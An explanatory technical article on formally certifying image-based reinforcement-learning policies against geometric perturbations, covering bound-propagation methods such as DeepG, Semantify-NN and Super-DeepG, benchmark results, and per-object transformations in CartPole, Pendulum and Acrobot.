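# Certifying image-based reinforcement-learning policies against geometric perturbations such as rotation and translation

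## Why a moved object or camera is hard to certify against

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that later actions receive more reward. The result is a policy, a function from observations to actions. In image-based reinforcement learning, the observation is an image or a short stack of recent images, and the policy is a neural network that maps thousands of pixel values to an action such as a steering angle or a motor force. Such policies play video games from the screen, and researchers study them for driving, drones and robot arms.

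A geometric perturbation is a rotation, shift or change of scale of the whole image or of something in it. It arises when a camera slips on its mount or an object moves. Certifying a policy against such a perturbation means proving that a statement about the policy's behaviour holds for every perturbation in a stated range, such as every rotation angle from 40° to 45°. Testing can find an angle at which the policy fails, but only a proof can rule out failure at the angles that weren't tested.

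Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write the system that such a proof must handle as a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(o(x(t))))

Here x(t) is the physical state at time step t. In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation function o turns the state into an image. In a simulator, o is the rendering program, and on a real robot it is the combination of scene, lens and sensor. The policy π turns the image into an action, and the dynamics f combine the current state with that action to give the next state. The next state produces the next image, so a poor action at one step changes all the images the policy receives afterwards.

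Of the three functions, o is the hardest to analyze. Engineers usually have a formula for f, and they can read the weights of the network π. But a real camera has no formula, and even a renderer is a program with tens of thousands of outputs. Most work on verifying learned controllers has avoided the problem by giving the controller the state itself, which makes o the identity.

### One picture, two causes

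Suppose a picture of a pendulum against a blank background is rotated by 5°. If only the camera rolled, the right torque is the same as for the unrotated picture, but if the pendulum swung by 5°, the right torque is different. The two events can produce identical pictures, so a policy that receives only the picture cannot respond correctly to both. Anyone certifying the policy therefore has to specify which event the certificate covers.

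In the equation, a knocked camera changes the function o, while a moved object changes the state x but not o. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing changes in camera position, orientation and field of view as changes in the distribution of observations given the state.

The same distinction arose earlier in data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) divide what determines an image into the state, which matters for the decision, and the context, such as the colour of the floor, which does not. Training on an altered image with the original action is valid only if the alteration leaves the state unchanged. They warn that rotating or flipping an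 image may change the state, because control tasks are sensitive to angles, and that the action may then need adjusting too.

When the camera moves, the policy should be invariant. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and Weng, 2024) defines a policy as invariant to an image transformation if, for every input, it gives each action the same probability before and after the transformation. When the scene moves, the policy should be equivariant, meaning that if the scene turns by some angle, the action turns with it. A robot that reaches north for a cup should reach north-east after the table turns 45° clockwise. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds both requirements into its training objective. One term pulls the action distributions together when the task is unchanged, and another pushes them apart when the target object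 has a new pose.

When the camera is knocked, the property to prove depends on the type of action. If the policy chooses from a few discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game, the natural certificate is that the chosen action stays the same over the whole parameter set. If the action is continuous, a network can't be expected to produce exactly the same output, so the certificate bounds the change instead. For example, it could guarantee that the torque changes by no more than a stated amount for every tilt up to 2°.

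Neither property suits an object that has really moved. A policy that always outputs zero is perfectly invariant but useless. The property worth proving here is that the trajectory is safe, for instance that the pole never leans more than 12° from upright, whatever actions the policy takes to keep it there. A safe trajectory is usually the final aim with a knocked camera too, and proving that the action is unchanged is an indirect way to show it. If the action is unchanged at every state along the way, the system follows the same path as it would have with the camera in place, so it is as safe as before.

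### Measured failures

The clearest measurements on reinforcement-learning agents come from Atari games. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) took agents trained with Double DQN, a standard algorithm, and altered every frame they received but not the game itself, so the correct action stayed the same. In Pong, rotating the frames by 3° lowered the average score to −20.6, and shifting them by two pixels along one axis and one along the other lowered it to −21.0, the score of a player who never wins a point. In BankHeist, a 1.4° rotation removed 99.7% of the difference between the agent's normal score and a fixed minimum for the game. A small perspective warp did about as much damage in both games.

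TimePilot held up better, losing 58% at 5°. Korkmaz used a different angle and offset for each game, so the figures show that each game has at least one damaging small change, not that every small change is damaging.

Tests in simulated three-dimensional scenes show similar results, with some exceptions. In *VIGOR* (2026), agents trained without rotated views all performed much worse once the camera turned, and none kept reliable control. Part of that loss was unavoidable because turning the camera sometimes left the cart entirely out of view. On Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the performance of the agents PIE-G, SRM and SVEA fell steeply as the camera change grew, while SGQN degraded least. CURL and VRL3 failed almost completely under new colours and video backgrounds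 but kept more of their performance under a new camera view.

Larger robot policies also have trouble with visual changes. Peng and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to fine-tune two vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. They note that policies tuned this way can still generalize poorly when visual conditions change at deployment. Adding their two training terms to PPO raised average success by 16.62 percentage points on one model and 9.10 on the other. Those averages include new lighting, textures, distracting objects and target poses as well as new viewpoints, so they do not isolate the effect of the camera.

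Much of the recent evidence on robot arms concerns policies trained only to imitate recorded demonstrations, so the numbers do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. But both types of policy use the same kinds of networks and cameras, and certification applies to the finished network, however it was trained.

In *SAVLA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GR00T N1.5, an open robot model from NVIDIA, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. They rotated the whole scene, including the table, objects and robot hand, about the vertical axis, so the correct action rotated too. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the model succeeded in 91.6% of standard trials. Its success rate averaged 41.5% over thirteen angles from −30° to +30°, including the unrotated scene, and 1.9% at 35° and 45° in either direction. On a physical arm doing pick-and-place, success dropped from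 70% with no rotation to 35% and 30% at the two ends of the range, though there were only twenty trials per angle.

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIEWPACT*, moved the camera instead of the scene. Their baseline, trained on demonstrations from one fixed viewpoint, succeeded in 37.4% of simulated trials from unseen viewpoints and in 5 of 160 trials on a real robot. They give no matching score from the original viewpoint, so it is unclear how much of the failure the camera change caused. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), which does include that comparison, a policy trained from a single view dropped to 7.5% success under randomized viewpoints, a relative loss of 88.5%. The effect also depends on which camera moves. In *AnyCamVLA* (2026), the success rate of the robot model π0.5 fell to 49.0% when the scene camera moved and to 28.6% when the wrist camera moved.

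Li and colleagues raised the GR00T baseline's average success rate over the thirteen angles to 74.5% by retraining it on views rendered from rotated cameras. Their own model, whose action-producing part is equivariant by construction, reached 90.4%. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only that part. A separate learned network estimates how far the scene has turned, and errors in this estimate or in the image correction that follows still affect the actions. The model's success rate at 35° and 45° was 64.5%.

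Tu and colleagues raised their average success rate in simulation from 37.4% to 78.4%, but success in the worst view was still 20%. A policy can have a good average over sampled viewpoints and still do badly from one of them, and a certificate has to cover the worst viewpoint.

### Certificates for pixel noise

Most methods for certifying neural networks address small, independent changes to pixel values rather than geometric perturbations. They measure the size of the change with an Lp norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The certificate states that the policy chooses the same action for every image in the ball of radius ε around a given image. This is a sensible model of sensor noise, and it also covers adversarial perturbations, which are faint patterns that an attacker computes to change a network's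 output.

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, moving a sharp vertical boundary between a black region and a white one by one pixel into the black region changes a whole column from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance between the two images is then 1, the maximum, so an L∞ ball around the original that contains the shifted image also contains every other possible image. To be certified on that ball, the policy would have to choose the same action for every input. A half-pixel shift is hardly better. It turns the column mid-grey, so the distance is 0.5, and a ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniformly mid-grey image.

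Switching to the Euclidean norm does not solve the problem. If a black pole one pixel wide and 50 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel on a white background, fifty pixels turn white and fifty turn black, so the L2 distance between the two images is √100 = 10. Erasing the pole changes only fifty pixels, for a distance of √50, or about 7.1. Any L2 ball centered on the original image that contains the moved pole therefore also contains the image with no pole, and a balancing policy should not be expected to treat those two alike. Estornell and colleagues make the general point that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and that an Lp bound wide enough to cover the change is vacuous.

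Korkmaz tested agents trained with two methods that aim at certified robustness inside an Lp ball. SA-DDQN penalizes the network if any image in the ball around the current one would make a different action look best. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on each action's value across the ball and penalizes overlap between the ranges for different actions. Under the rotations and shifts described above, agents from both methods lost at least 99.2% of their score in Pong and BankHeist, while ordinary agents lost between 98.9% and 100%.

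Korkmaz concludes that certified training leaves agents less robust than ordinary training. The gap for rotation and shift at these settings is too small to support that conclusion. Stronger support comes from a sweep over brightness, in which a range of settings ruined the certified agents' performance but barely affected the ordinary agents. These results don't contradict the original certificates, because a rotated frame lies outside the ball they cover.

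A colour image of 100 × 100 pixels holds 30,000 numbers, but a rotation is described by a single number, its angle, and a sideways shift by its offset. As the angle runs from 40° to 45°, the image traces a curve through a 30,000-dimensional space. Any ball around that curve consists almost entirely of images that no rotation could produce. Certification against geometric perturbations works with the curve, or a thin region around it. A certificate guarantees that the property holds for every parameter value κ in the range.

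### Kinds of guarantee

A certification method is sound if it never issues a false certificate. A sound method may still return no answer for a safe policy, and practical methods often do.

A one-step certificate bounds the action a policy chooses for a single image and its transformed versions. It does not cover the next image, which depends on that action. A closed-loop certificate includes this feedback. It starts from a set of possible states and uses the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Computing this set exactly is usually intractable, so verifiers compute an outer approximation, a simpler shape such as a box that contains it. If the box contains no forbidden states, the real system cannot reach one. If the box does contain a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that part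 of the box. The approximation error also accumulates, since each step starts from the whole previous box, including any states the system cannot reach.

Deterministic guarantees hold for everything in the stated set, while probabilistic guarantees leave a stated chance of error. Most probabilistic guarantees rely on sampling, and Estornell and colleagues describe the usual tradeoff, in which more computation gives a higher probability that the bound holds. Later cases use two probabilistic techniques. Randomized smoothing takes a majority decision over randomly altered copies of the image, and conformal calibration sets a bound from held-out examples.

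Every guarantee also depends on a model of the world. If a learned image generator replaces the camera in that model, a correct proof about the generator may not hold for the real camera.

### Passing a set of images through a network

To prove a property for a range of images, a verifier has to pass the whole range through the network at once. A network of three neurons can show how this works.

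Take two neighbouring pixels and a white bar, one pixel wide, that slides from the first to the second against a black background. Let κ be the offset, from 0 to 1. With linear blending between pixels, the first has value p₁ = 1 − κ and the second p₂ = κ. The network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

- h₁ = max(0, p₁ + p₂)
- h₂ = max(0, p₁ − p₂)
- a = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in such networks. Suppose the output a is a force on a cart, positive to the right, and we want to prove that the policy never pushes left, so a ≥ 0 for every κ. This network is small enough to solve the problem directly. The sum p₁ + p₂ is always 1, so h₁ = 1. The difference is 1 − 2κ, so a equals 2κ up to κ = 1/2 and 1 after that. The force therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the property holds.

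Interval propagation replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits forward. Both pixels lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2] and their difference in [−1, 1], which gives h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The output a is smallest when h₁ is smallest and h₂ is largest, so a lies in [−1, 2]. These limits are sound because they contain the true range, but they do not prove a ≥ 0. The value −1 comes from pairing h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which cannot occur because h₁ is 0 only when both pixels are black, and then h₂ is also 0. Interval propagation allows this pair because it limits each neuron separately and ignores how the neurons depend on each other.

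Linear relaxation keeps part of that record. Instead of two constants it encloses each neuron between two linear functions of its input. The input of h₁ is never negative, so h₁ is exactly p₁ + p₂. The input z of h₂ runs from −1 to 1, where the ReLU bends. It lies below the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and above the line 0. A lower bound on a needs the upper line for h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign:

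a ≥ (p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ − p₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5p₁ + 1.5p₂ − 0.5

The upper bound uses the line 0 and a ≤ p₁ + p₂. If we know only that each pixel lies in [0, 1], the computed range is [−0.5, 2], which is tighter than before but still not a proof. The geometry gives p₁ = 1 − κ and p₂ = κ. With these values, the lower bound becomes κ, which is at least 0, and the upper bound becomes 1. The computed range is then [0, 1], which matches the true range, so certification succeeds.

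| What the verifier knows about the pixels | Method | Range found for a |
|---|---|---|
| each lies between 0 and 1 | interval propagation | −1 to 2 |
| each lies between 0 and 1 | linear relaxation | −0.5 to 2 |
| p₁ = 1 − κ and p₂ = κ | linear relaxation | 0 to 1 |

CROWN does this calculation for large networks. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the upper or lower line at each neuron depending on the sign of the weight multiplying that neuron's output. This bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. CROWN then takes the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper function over the input set. Estornell and colleagues use the same method for the dynamics f because it also handles trigonometric functions and the other operations in equations of motion.

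The method loses precision because of the gap between the lines. At z = 0 the ReLU equals 0 and its upper line equals 0.5, and if the input range were [−2, 2] the gap there would be 1. Wide parameter sets give wide input ranges at many neurons, and in a deep network the gaps add up until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

Splitting the parameter set at κ = 0.5 makes the relaxation exact in each half, because the input of h₂ is never negative when κ is between 0 and 0.5 and never positive when κ is between 0.5 and 1. Cutting a range of angles into a hundred pieces requires only a hundred runs, but halving every side of a 30,000-dimensional box of pixel values would produce 2^30,000 smaller boxes.

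In the sliding-bar example, the pixel values were exact linear functions of κ, but in a rotated photograph, each pixel's value follows a curve with kinks as the angle changes. Certification then requires linear functions that bound this curve from above and below. According to Estornell and colleagues, applying CROWN directly to the rotation can take an intractable amount of memory and return vacuous bounds, so the pixel values need a separate bounding method.

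## Bounding the pixels of one rotated or shifted image

The methods for computing a lower and an upper line for each pixel come from image classification, where they are used to prove that a network gives a rotated digit or traffic sign the same label as the upright one. They carry over easily to policies because the bounds depend on the image and the transformation but not on the network.

### The value of one transformed pixel

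A program that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, at coordinates (u, v), it applies the inverse transformation T⁻¹ to find the point in the old image that the pixel came from. It reads the brightness there and then adjusts contrast and brightness:

p(κ) = α · I(T⁻¹(u, v)) + β

Here α sets the contrast, β sets the brightness, and I is an interpolation rule. The transformation parameters κ consist of α, β and the parameters of T, such as an angle. For a rotation by φ about the centre of the image,

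T⁻¹(u, v) = (u cos φ + v sin φ, −u sin φ + v cos φ)

For a shift, T⁻¹ subtracts the offset from the coordinates, and for a change of scale it divides them by the scale factor.

The source point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. In bilinear interpolation, the old pixel at (k, l) contributes to the point (x, y) with weight max(0, 1 − |x − k|) · max(0, 1 − |y − l|), so nearer pixels count for more. For example, at an angle of 30°, the new pixel at (3, 0) has its source point at (2.60, −1.50). The old pixels at (3, −1) and (3, −2) each get weight 0.30, and those at (2, −1) and (2, −2) each get 0.20.

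Now suppose the old image is black except for one white pixel at (3, −1), and the angle grows from 0° to 30°. The source point moves along an arc, and the value of the new pixel rises from 0 to 0.83 at 19.5°, then falls to 0.30. The curve of value against angle has a kink at 19.5°, because the source point crosses into another square of four pixels there and different pixels enter the average. The curve bends downwards before the kink and upwards after it, so it is neither convex nor concave. In a photograph, the source point of a pixel far from the centre crosses many such squares, and the curve can rise and fall several times.

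If the source point lies outside the original image, the pixel is usually filled with black. A real camera that rolled would record more of the scene at these pixels near the image's edges, so a certificate for this formula does not fully cover camera roll.

### DeepG

The obvious way to bound this formula is to bound each operation in turn: the sine and cosine, then the weights, then the products and the sum. Every operation adds some slack, and the slack accumulates. In 2019 Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which treats the whole formula as one curve and fits lines to the result. DeepG cuts the parameter set into pieces and handles each pixel separately on each piece. For the lower line it goes through four steps:

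1. It picks random parameter values in the piece and computes the pixel's value at each.
2. It finds the line that lies closest to these samples on average without going above any of them. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly.
3. It computes a limit on how far the line rises above the true curve anywhere in the piece, including between the samples.
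4. It lowers the line by that amount.

The upper line comes from the same steps with the directions reversed.

Balunović and colleagues compute a lower bound on the value of one pixel of a handwritten digit as the rotation angle φ goes from 0 to π/4. At angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 and stays below the others. But the line isn't a valid lower bound, because it equals 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel value can exceed 1. The search for the worst violation returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG subtracts both from the line to get 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is sound.

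The search for the worst violation turns the fit into a proof. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep a function can be. If the violation is 0.03 at the middle of an interval 0.1 wide, and its slope never exceeds 0.4, it cannot exceed 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05 anywhere in that interval. DeepG gets the slope limit by applying interval propagation to the derivative of the pixel formula.

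DeepG searches by branch and bound. It keeps a list of intervals (boxes, if there are several parameters), each with a ceiling computed in this way. It takes the interval with the highest ceiling, splits it into smaller ones and computes their ceilings, which are lower because the intervals are narrower. It drops any interval whose ceiling is at most the tolerance ε above the largest violation found so far, and it stops when no intervals are left.

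An unlucky choice of samples gives a poor line, so the search finds a large violation and the final bound is loose but still sound.

Balunović and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal. The optimal lower line is the sound line with the least area between it and the curve, or the least volume if there are several parameters. They prove that for any δ > 0, with enough samples, DeepG's line leaves an area within δ + ε of that minimum with high probability. The probability applies only to the bound's tightness, not to its soundness.

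In practice, a modest number of samples is enough. In a test that combined rotations of up to 2° with scaling of up to 5%, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 certified 54.8% of images. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised this share to 96.5%, while the time to compute the bounds rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 certified 98.2%, but computing the bounds took 46 seconds.

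### How good the best line can be

Even the best linear bound is exact only when the pixel's value is a linear function of κ. This was true in the example of the white bar sliding from one pixel to the next, where linear bounds showed that the two pixels sum to exactly 1, while intervals showed only that the sum is between 0 and 2.

If the bar slides on to a third pixel, κ runs from 0 to 2. The middle pixel brightens until κ = 1 and then darkens, so its curve is a tent. The best line below the tent is the constant 0, and no line above it does better than the constant 1. The three pixels still always sum to 1, but adding up their best lines gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, and intervals would give 0 to 3. If the verifier splits the range of κ at 1, every curve is straight within each half, and the lines again give a sum of exactly 1.

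*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general limit. A verifier based on linear relaxation that certifies a set of images in one pass also certifies every blend of those images. A blend of a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right is a faint picture of two poles. This picture never occurs, and the policy may well choose a different action for it. Certifying a wide range of angles in one pass can therefore be impossible even when the policy behaves correctly at every angle. The remedy is to split the range into pieces, which every method here does in some form.

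### What DeepG certified

The tests used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified images for all rotations within ±30°, while interval bounds certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, DeepG certified 77.0% and interval bounds certified none. When scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness varied at once, DeepG certified 34.0%. On CIFAR-10, it certified 87.8% for rotations within ±10°. Later papers report the CIFAR-10 result as 65% because they divide by all test images, including those the network misclassifies without rotation.

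These networks had fewer than 50,000 neurons. On a residual network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG's bounds were enough to certify 91.1% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, but only for rotations within ±2°. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and passing them through the network took another 528 seconds.

Training made a large difference. For the two-pixel shifts on MNIST, a network with standard training reached 12.0%. Adding randomly shifted images to the training data raised this to 46.5%, and also adding adversarial pixel noise raised it to 77.0%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack in the pixel bounds acts like noise in the network's input, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify. An agent trained without shifted images or adversarial noise would probably do much worse than the headline figures.

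### The transformation as extra layers

In Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues write the transformation as a few network layers and attach them to the front of the classifier. The combined network takes a single number, the angle, as input, so an existing verifier for Lp balls can bound the output over an interval of angles. This works well for changes of hue or brightness, which are almost linear. Rotation is much harder because the weight that connects an old pixel to a new one is zero for most angles and jumps to as much as 1 within a very small range of angles.

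On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a single pass certified rotations up to 0.008° on average. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that plain splitting would take about 40,000 pieces. Their alternative, implicit splitting, computes the input range of every neuron separately for each piece, merges the ranges, and builds one relaxation for all the pieces. With 0.5° intervals, each divided into a hundred implicit pieces, the average certified angle on the same network rose to 10.65°. A grid search found misclassified rotations at 30.81° on average, so the true limit lies between the two. The gap was much smaller on German traffic signs, where the average certified angle was 31.53° and the grid search found misclassifications at 33.43°.

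For shifts, Semantify-NN tries every whole-pixel offset. This leaves out fractional shifts, such as an object moving by half a pixel, which a policy will routinely encounter.

### More lines or more pieces

DeepG's bounds leave room for improvement in two directions. A method can use more lines per pixel or cut the parameter set more finely.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses more lines, taking the maximum of several as the lower bound and the minimum of several as the upper bound. In the sliding-bar example, two upper lines, κ and 2 − κ, fit the tent exactly. The lower bound doesn't improve, because a maximum of lines is convex and cannot follow a peak. Each line comes from its own small linear program. Then, as in DeepG, a Lipschitz search makes the combined bound sound. The verifier has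 to run only once for the whole range.

With two lines instead of one, the share of MNIST images certified on a small convolutional network rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10°, and average time fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds. Each test used only 50 images, and the rotation range was not split. When Batten and colleagues split the range as DeepG does, most of the advantage disappeared. For combined rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG had certified 54.2% of images. Single lines with a stronger network verifier reached 65.0%, and the extra lines added one more percentage point.

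*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach, using crude bounds and very many pieces. Its verifier uses plain intervals for both the pixels and the network. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the size of the image but not on its content, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them once and reuse them for thousands of images. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and the verifier stores only the rest.

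Intervals this crude fail on most ordinary networks, so Yang and colleagues also changed the training. At each step, their method picks a random angle and computes both the usual loss at that angle and the worst loss the interval bounds allow within a narrow range around it. Training on a weighted sum of the two makes the network easy to certify with intervals. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 80.5% of images correctly, and the verifier certified 63.2% for rotations within ±10° in 0.47 seconds per image. DeepG certified 65% in 78 seconds per image, on its own network with 71.2% accuracy.

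The latest method, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's lines but computes them fast enough to use many pieces. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026) developed it at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, with runway detection in mind. They prove that the best line for a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so a GPU can try every sample and calculate the best slope by formula, without linear-programming software. They also replace the step-by-step search for the worst violation with a fixed grid of N cells, which the GPU checks all at once.

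The table compares the methods on MNIST rotations within ±30°. Each share is a fraction of all test images. Cohen and colleagues ran every method except the piecewise-linear one, for which they quote published results.

| Method | Network | Pieces | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | DeepG's | 10 | 86% | 48.4 |
| Piecewise-linear bounds | DeepG's | 10 | 91% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | DeepG's | 10 | 86% | 1.14 |
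| DeepG | DeepG's | 60 | 98% | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | DeepG's | 60 | 98% | 0.40 |
| Yang and colleagues' verifier | DeepG's | 24,000 | 70% | 2.81 |
| Yang and colleagues' verifier | their own | 240 | 94.2% | 0.002 |

Cutting the range into 60 pieces instead of 10 helps more than adding lines. Super-DeepG also runs faster with 60 pieces, because narrow pieces need far fewer samples and grid cells. Yang and colleagues' intervals do very well on the network they trained for the purpose, but on DeepG's network they certify only 70%, even with a hundred times as many pieces. Increasing the number from 24,000 to 240,000 does not raise that share. Cohen and colleagues report a speedup of up to 526 times over DeepG, but part of that comes from running Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU.

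Larger images remain difficult to certify. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations within ±5°, using a network that had no geometric training and classifies 59% of images correctly. Cohen and colleagues also mention a 2025 method based on Hölder optimization but class it as unsound.

The number of parameters limits Super-DeepG more than the number of pixels does. Its grid has N^d cells for d parameters. With N = 250, that makes 62,500 cells per pixel for a shift in two directions and about 3.9 billion per pixel for four parameters. The Super-DeepG experiments use at most two parameters.

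### From a class label to an action

All of these tests involve classifiers. Estornell and colleagues note that geometric certification had previously covered only open-loop models, whose output does not affect the next input. But a policy with discrete actions has the same form as a classifier. In a Double DQN agent, for example, the network gives each action a a score Q(a), its estimate of future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Let a* be the action it takes for the untransformed image. The one-step certificate is then

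Q(a*) − Q(a) > 0 for every other action a and every κ in the parameter set

The verifier should bound this difference directly, by subtracting the scores in an extra final layer before computing any bounds. Suppose one action scores 1 + 5κ and another scores 5κ, with κ between 0 and 1. The difference is always exactly 1, but bounding each score separately gives ranges of 1 to 6 and 0 to 5, which overlap and leave the comparison inconclusive.

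A classifier's certificate refers to the correct label, but game frames have no labels for the correct action, so a policy's certificate has to refer to the action the policy chooses on the untransformed image. The certificate therefore proves consistency, and a policy that chooses badly on the original image can be certified to make the same bad choice at every angle.

Certification can also fail for harmless reasons, because in many game states several actions are about equally good. When the ball in Pong is moving away, it hardly matters whether the paddle goes up or down, so the scores are close and a small rotation can change which one is highest. A low certified share is therefore weaker evidence of danger for a policy than for a classifier. One solution is to certify that the chosen action always belongs to a set of acceptable ones.

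For a continuous action, the verifier computes an interval containing the network's possible outputs for each piece of the parameter set, then takes the smallest interval that contains all of these intervals. The certificate holds if that interval stays within a stated distance of the original action. Yang and colleagues did this for a network that steers a car from a 66 × 200 colour image. They trained it on recorded steering angles, not by reinforcement learning, and certified it for image rotations within ±2°.

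With ordinary training, the certified interval was 180° wide, which covers every steering angle the network can output. The network may still steer well when the image rotates, but intervals are too crude to prove it. Certified training narrowed the interval to 5.43° on average. It also reduced the average error on unrotated images from 6.07° to 5.36°, although a network trained with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, had a lower error of 4.85°.

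This kind of training looks feasible for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues point out that other certified training methods can use their geometric bounds in place of an Lp ball. RADIAL, which penalizes overlap between the score ranges of different actions, could compute those ranges over a narrow interval of angles.

Certification took 0.11 seconds per driving image on a data-centre GPU that processed images in large batches. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces one every 0.033 seconds, so engineers can certify recorded images in advance, but not every frame as the car drives.

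### When the policy receives several frames

A single image doesn't show how fast objects are moving, so many policies receive a stack of recent frames, often four. The pixel formula still applies to each frame, but a stack also requires specifying how the frames' parameters relate to each other.

If the camera slipped before the first of the four frames, all four share the same κ. The verifier has four times as many pixels to bound but no additional parameters. However, it must treat κ as one shared variable. Suppose a neuron subtracts one frame from the next to detect movement, and the scene contains a white pixel that stays still. With a shared offset κ, that pixel's location has the value 1 − κ in both frames, so the difference is 0. If the verifier gives each frame its own offset between 0 and 1, the difference ranges from −1 to 1, and the bounds include movement that never happened.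 Constant bounds have the same defect because they omit how each pixel's value depends on κ.

If the camera slips while the stack is filling, the older frames are untransformed and the newer ones have the offset κ. The images then show a sudden movement, and the policy may react to it. In a stack of four frames, the slip can fall between any two consecutive frames, which gives three cases. Each case needs its own certificate, but still has only one parameter if the slip has one.

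Certifying against a vibrating camera takes much more computation, because every frame has its own parameters. Computing the pixel bounds takes only four times as much, since each frame depends only on its own angle. But if the verifier splits each frame's range of angles into 20 pieces, it must pass 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations through the network.

When an object moves, the frames differ because of its speed. If a pendulum swings at a constant rate over four frames, its current angle and angular velocity determine all four images. In general, the earlier frames also depend on the actions the policy took at the time, so the verifier has to include those actions. Estornell and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, in which the policy receives one image and measured values such as the velocity, which the verifier treats as additional pixels.

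## Objects that move separately in CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot

When the cart in CartPole slides right and the pole tips left, no single rotation or shift turns the old image into the new one. The pole moves with the cart and also turns, while the background stays still. DeepG and its successors transform the whole image at once, so on their own they cannot bound the pixel changes in this scene.

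In a July 2025 preprint, Estornell and colleagues transform each object separately and then reassemble the image. They also analyze the closed loop, passing the image bounds through the policy and the dynamics to get a reachable set. They test policies trained with PPO on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, three tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a single rod upright and hold it there. Acrobot has two arms joined end to end and hanging from a pivot, with a motor only at the joint between them. The aim is to swing the free end above a set height.

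The uncertainty in these tests is in the objects, not the camera. The verifier starts from a range of states, such as arm angles between 40° and 45°, and each angle produces a different image.

### Cutting the scene into entities

An entity is a part of the picture that moves as one piece, such as the cart or the pole. Before verification, someone has to give each entity i a colour layer Yᵢ, a mask αᵢ and a geometric transformation. The mask is an image whose value is 1 at the pixels the entity covers and 0 elsewhere. When the entity rotates, interpolation can leave values between 0 and 1 along its edges. This setup is done once per environment and can be reused for any policy that acts there.

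For each entity i, a function μᵢ maps the state to the transformation parameters that place the entity in the image. Pendulum has one moving entity, the rod, whose only parameter is its angle. In CartPole, the cart has a sideways offset, and the pole has the same offset and an angle. Velocities don't affect the image, so Acrobot's image depends only on two of its four state variables, the joint angles θ₁ and θ₂.

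Acrobot's first arm turns about the pivot, so μ₁ = θ₁. The second arm turns too, but the first arm also carries it along. If the first arm is r pixels long, Estornell and colleagues give the second arm three parameters:

μ₂ = (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁, θ₂)

The program rotates the second arm by θ₂ and then shifts it to the end of the first arm, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁).

This formula is correct if θ₂ is the second arm's angle in the picture. But the standard Gym version of Acrobot measures θ₂ relative to the first arm, so the second arm turns by θ₁ + θ₂ in the picture. In the paper's example, θ₁ lies between 45° and 50° and θ₂ between 10° and 13°. Under Gym's convention, the second arm's rotation would run from 55° to 63°, a range of 8° instead of 3°.

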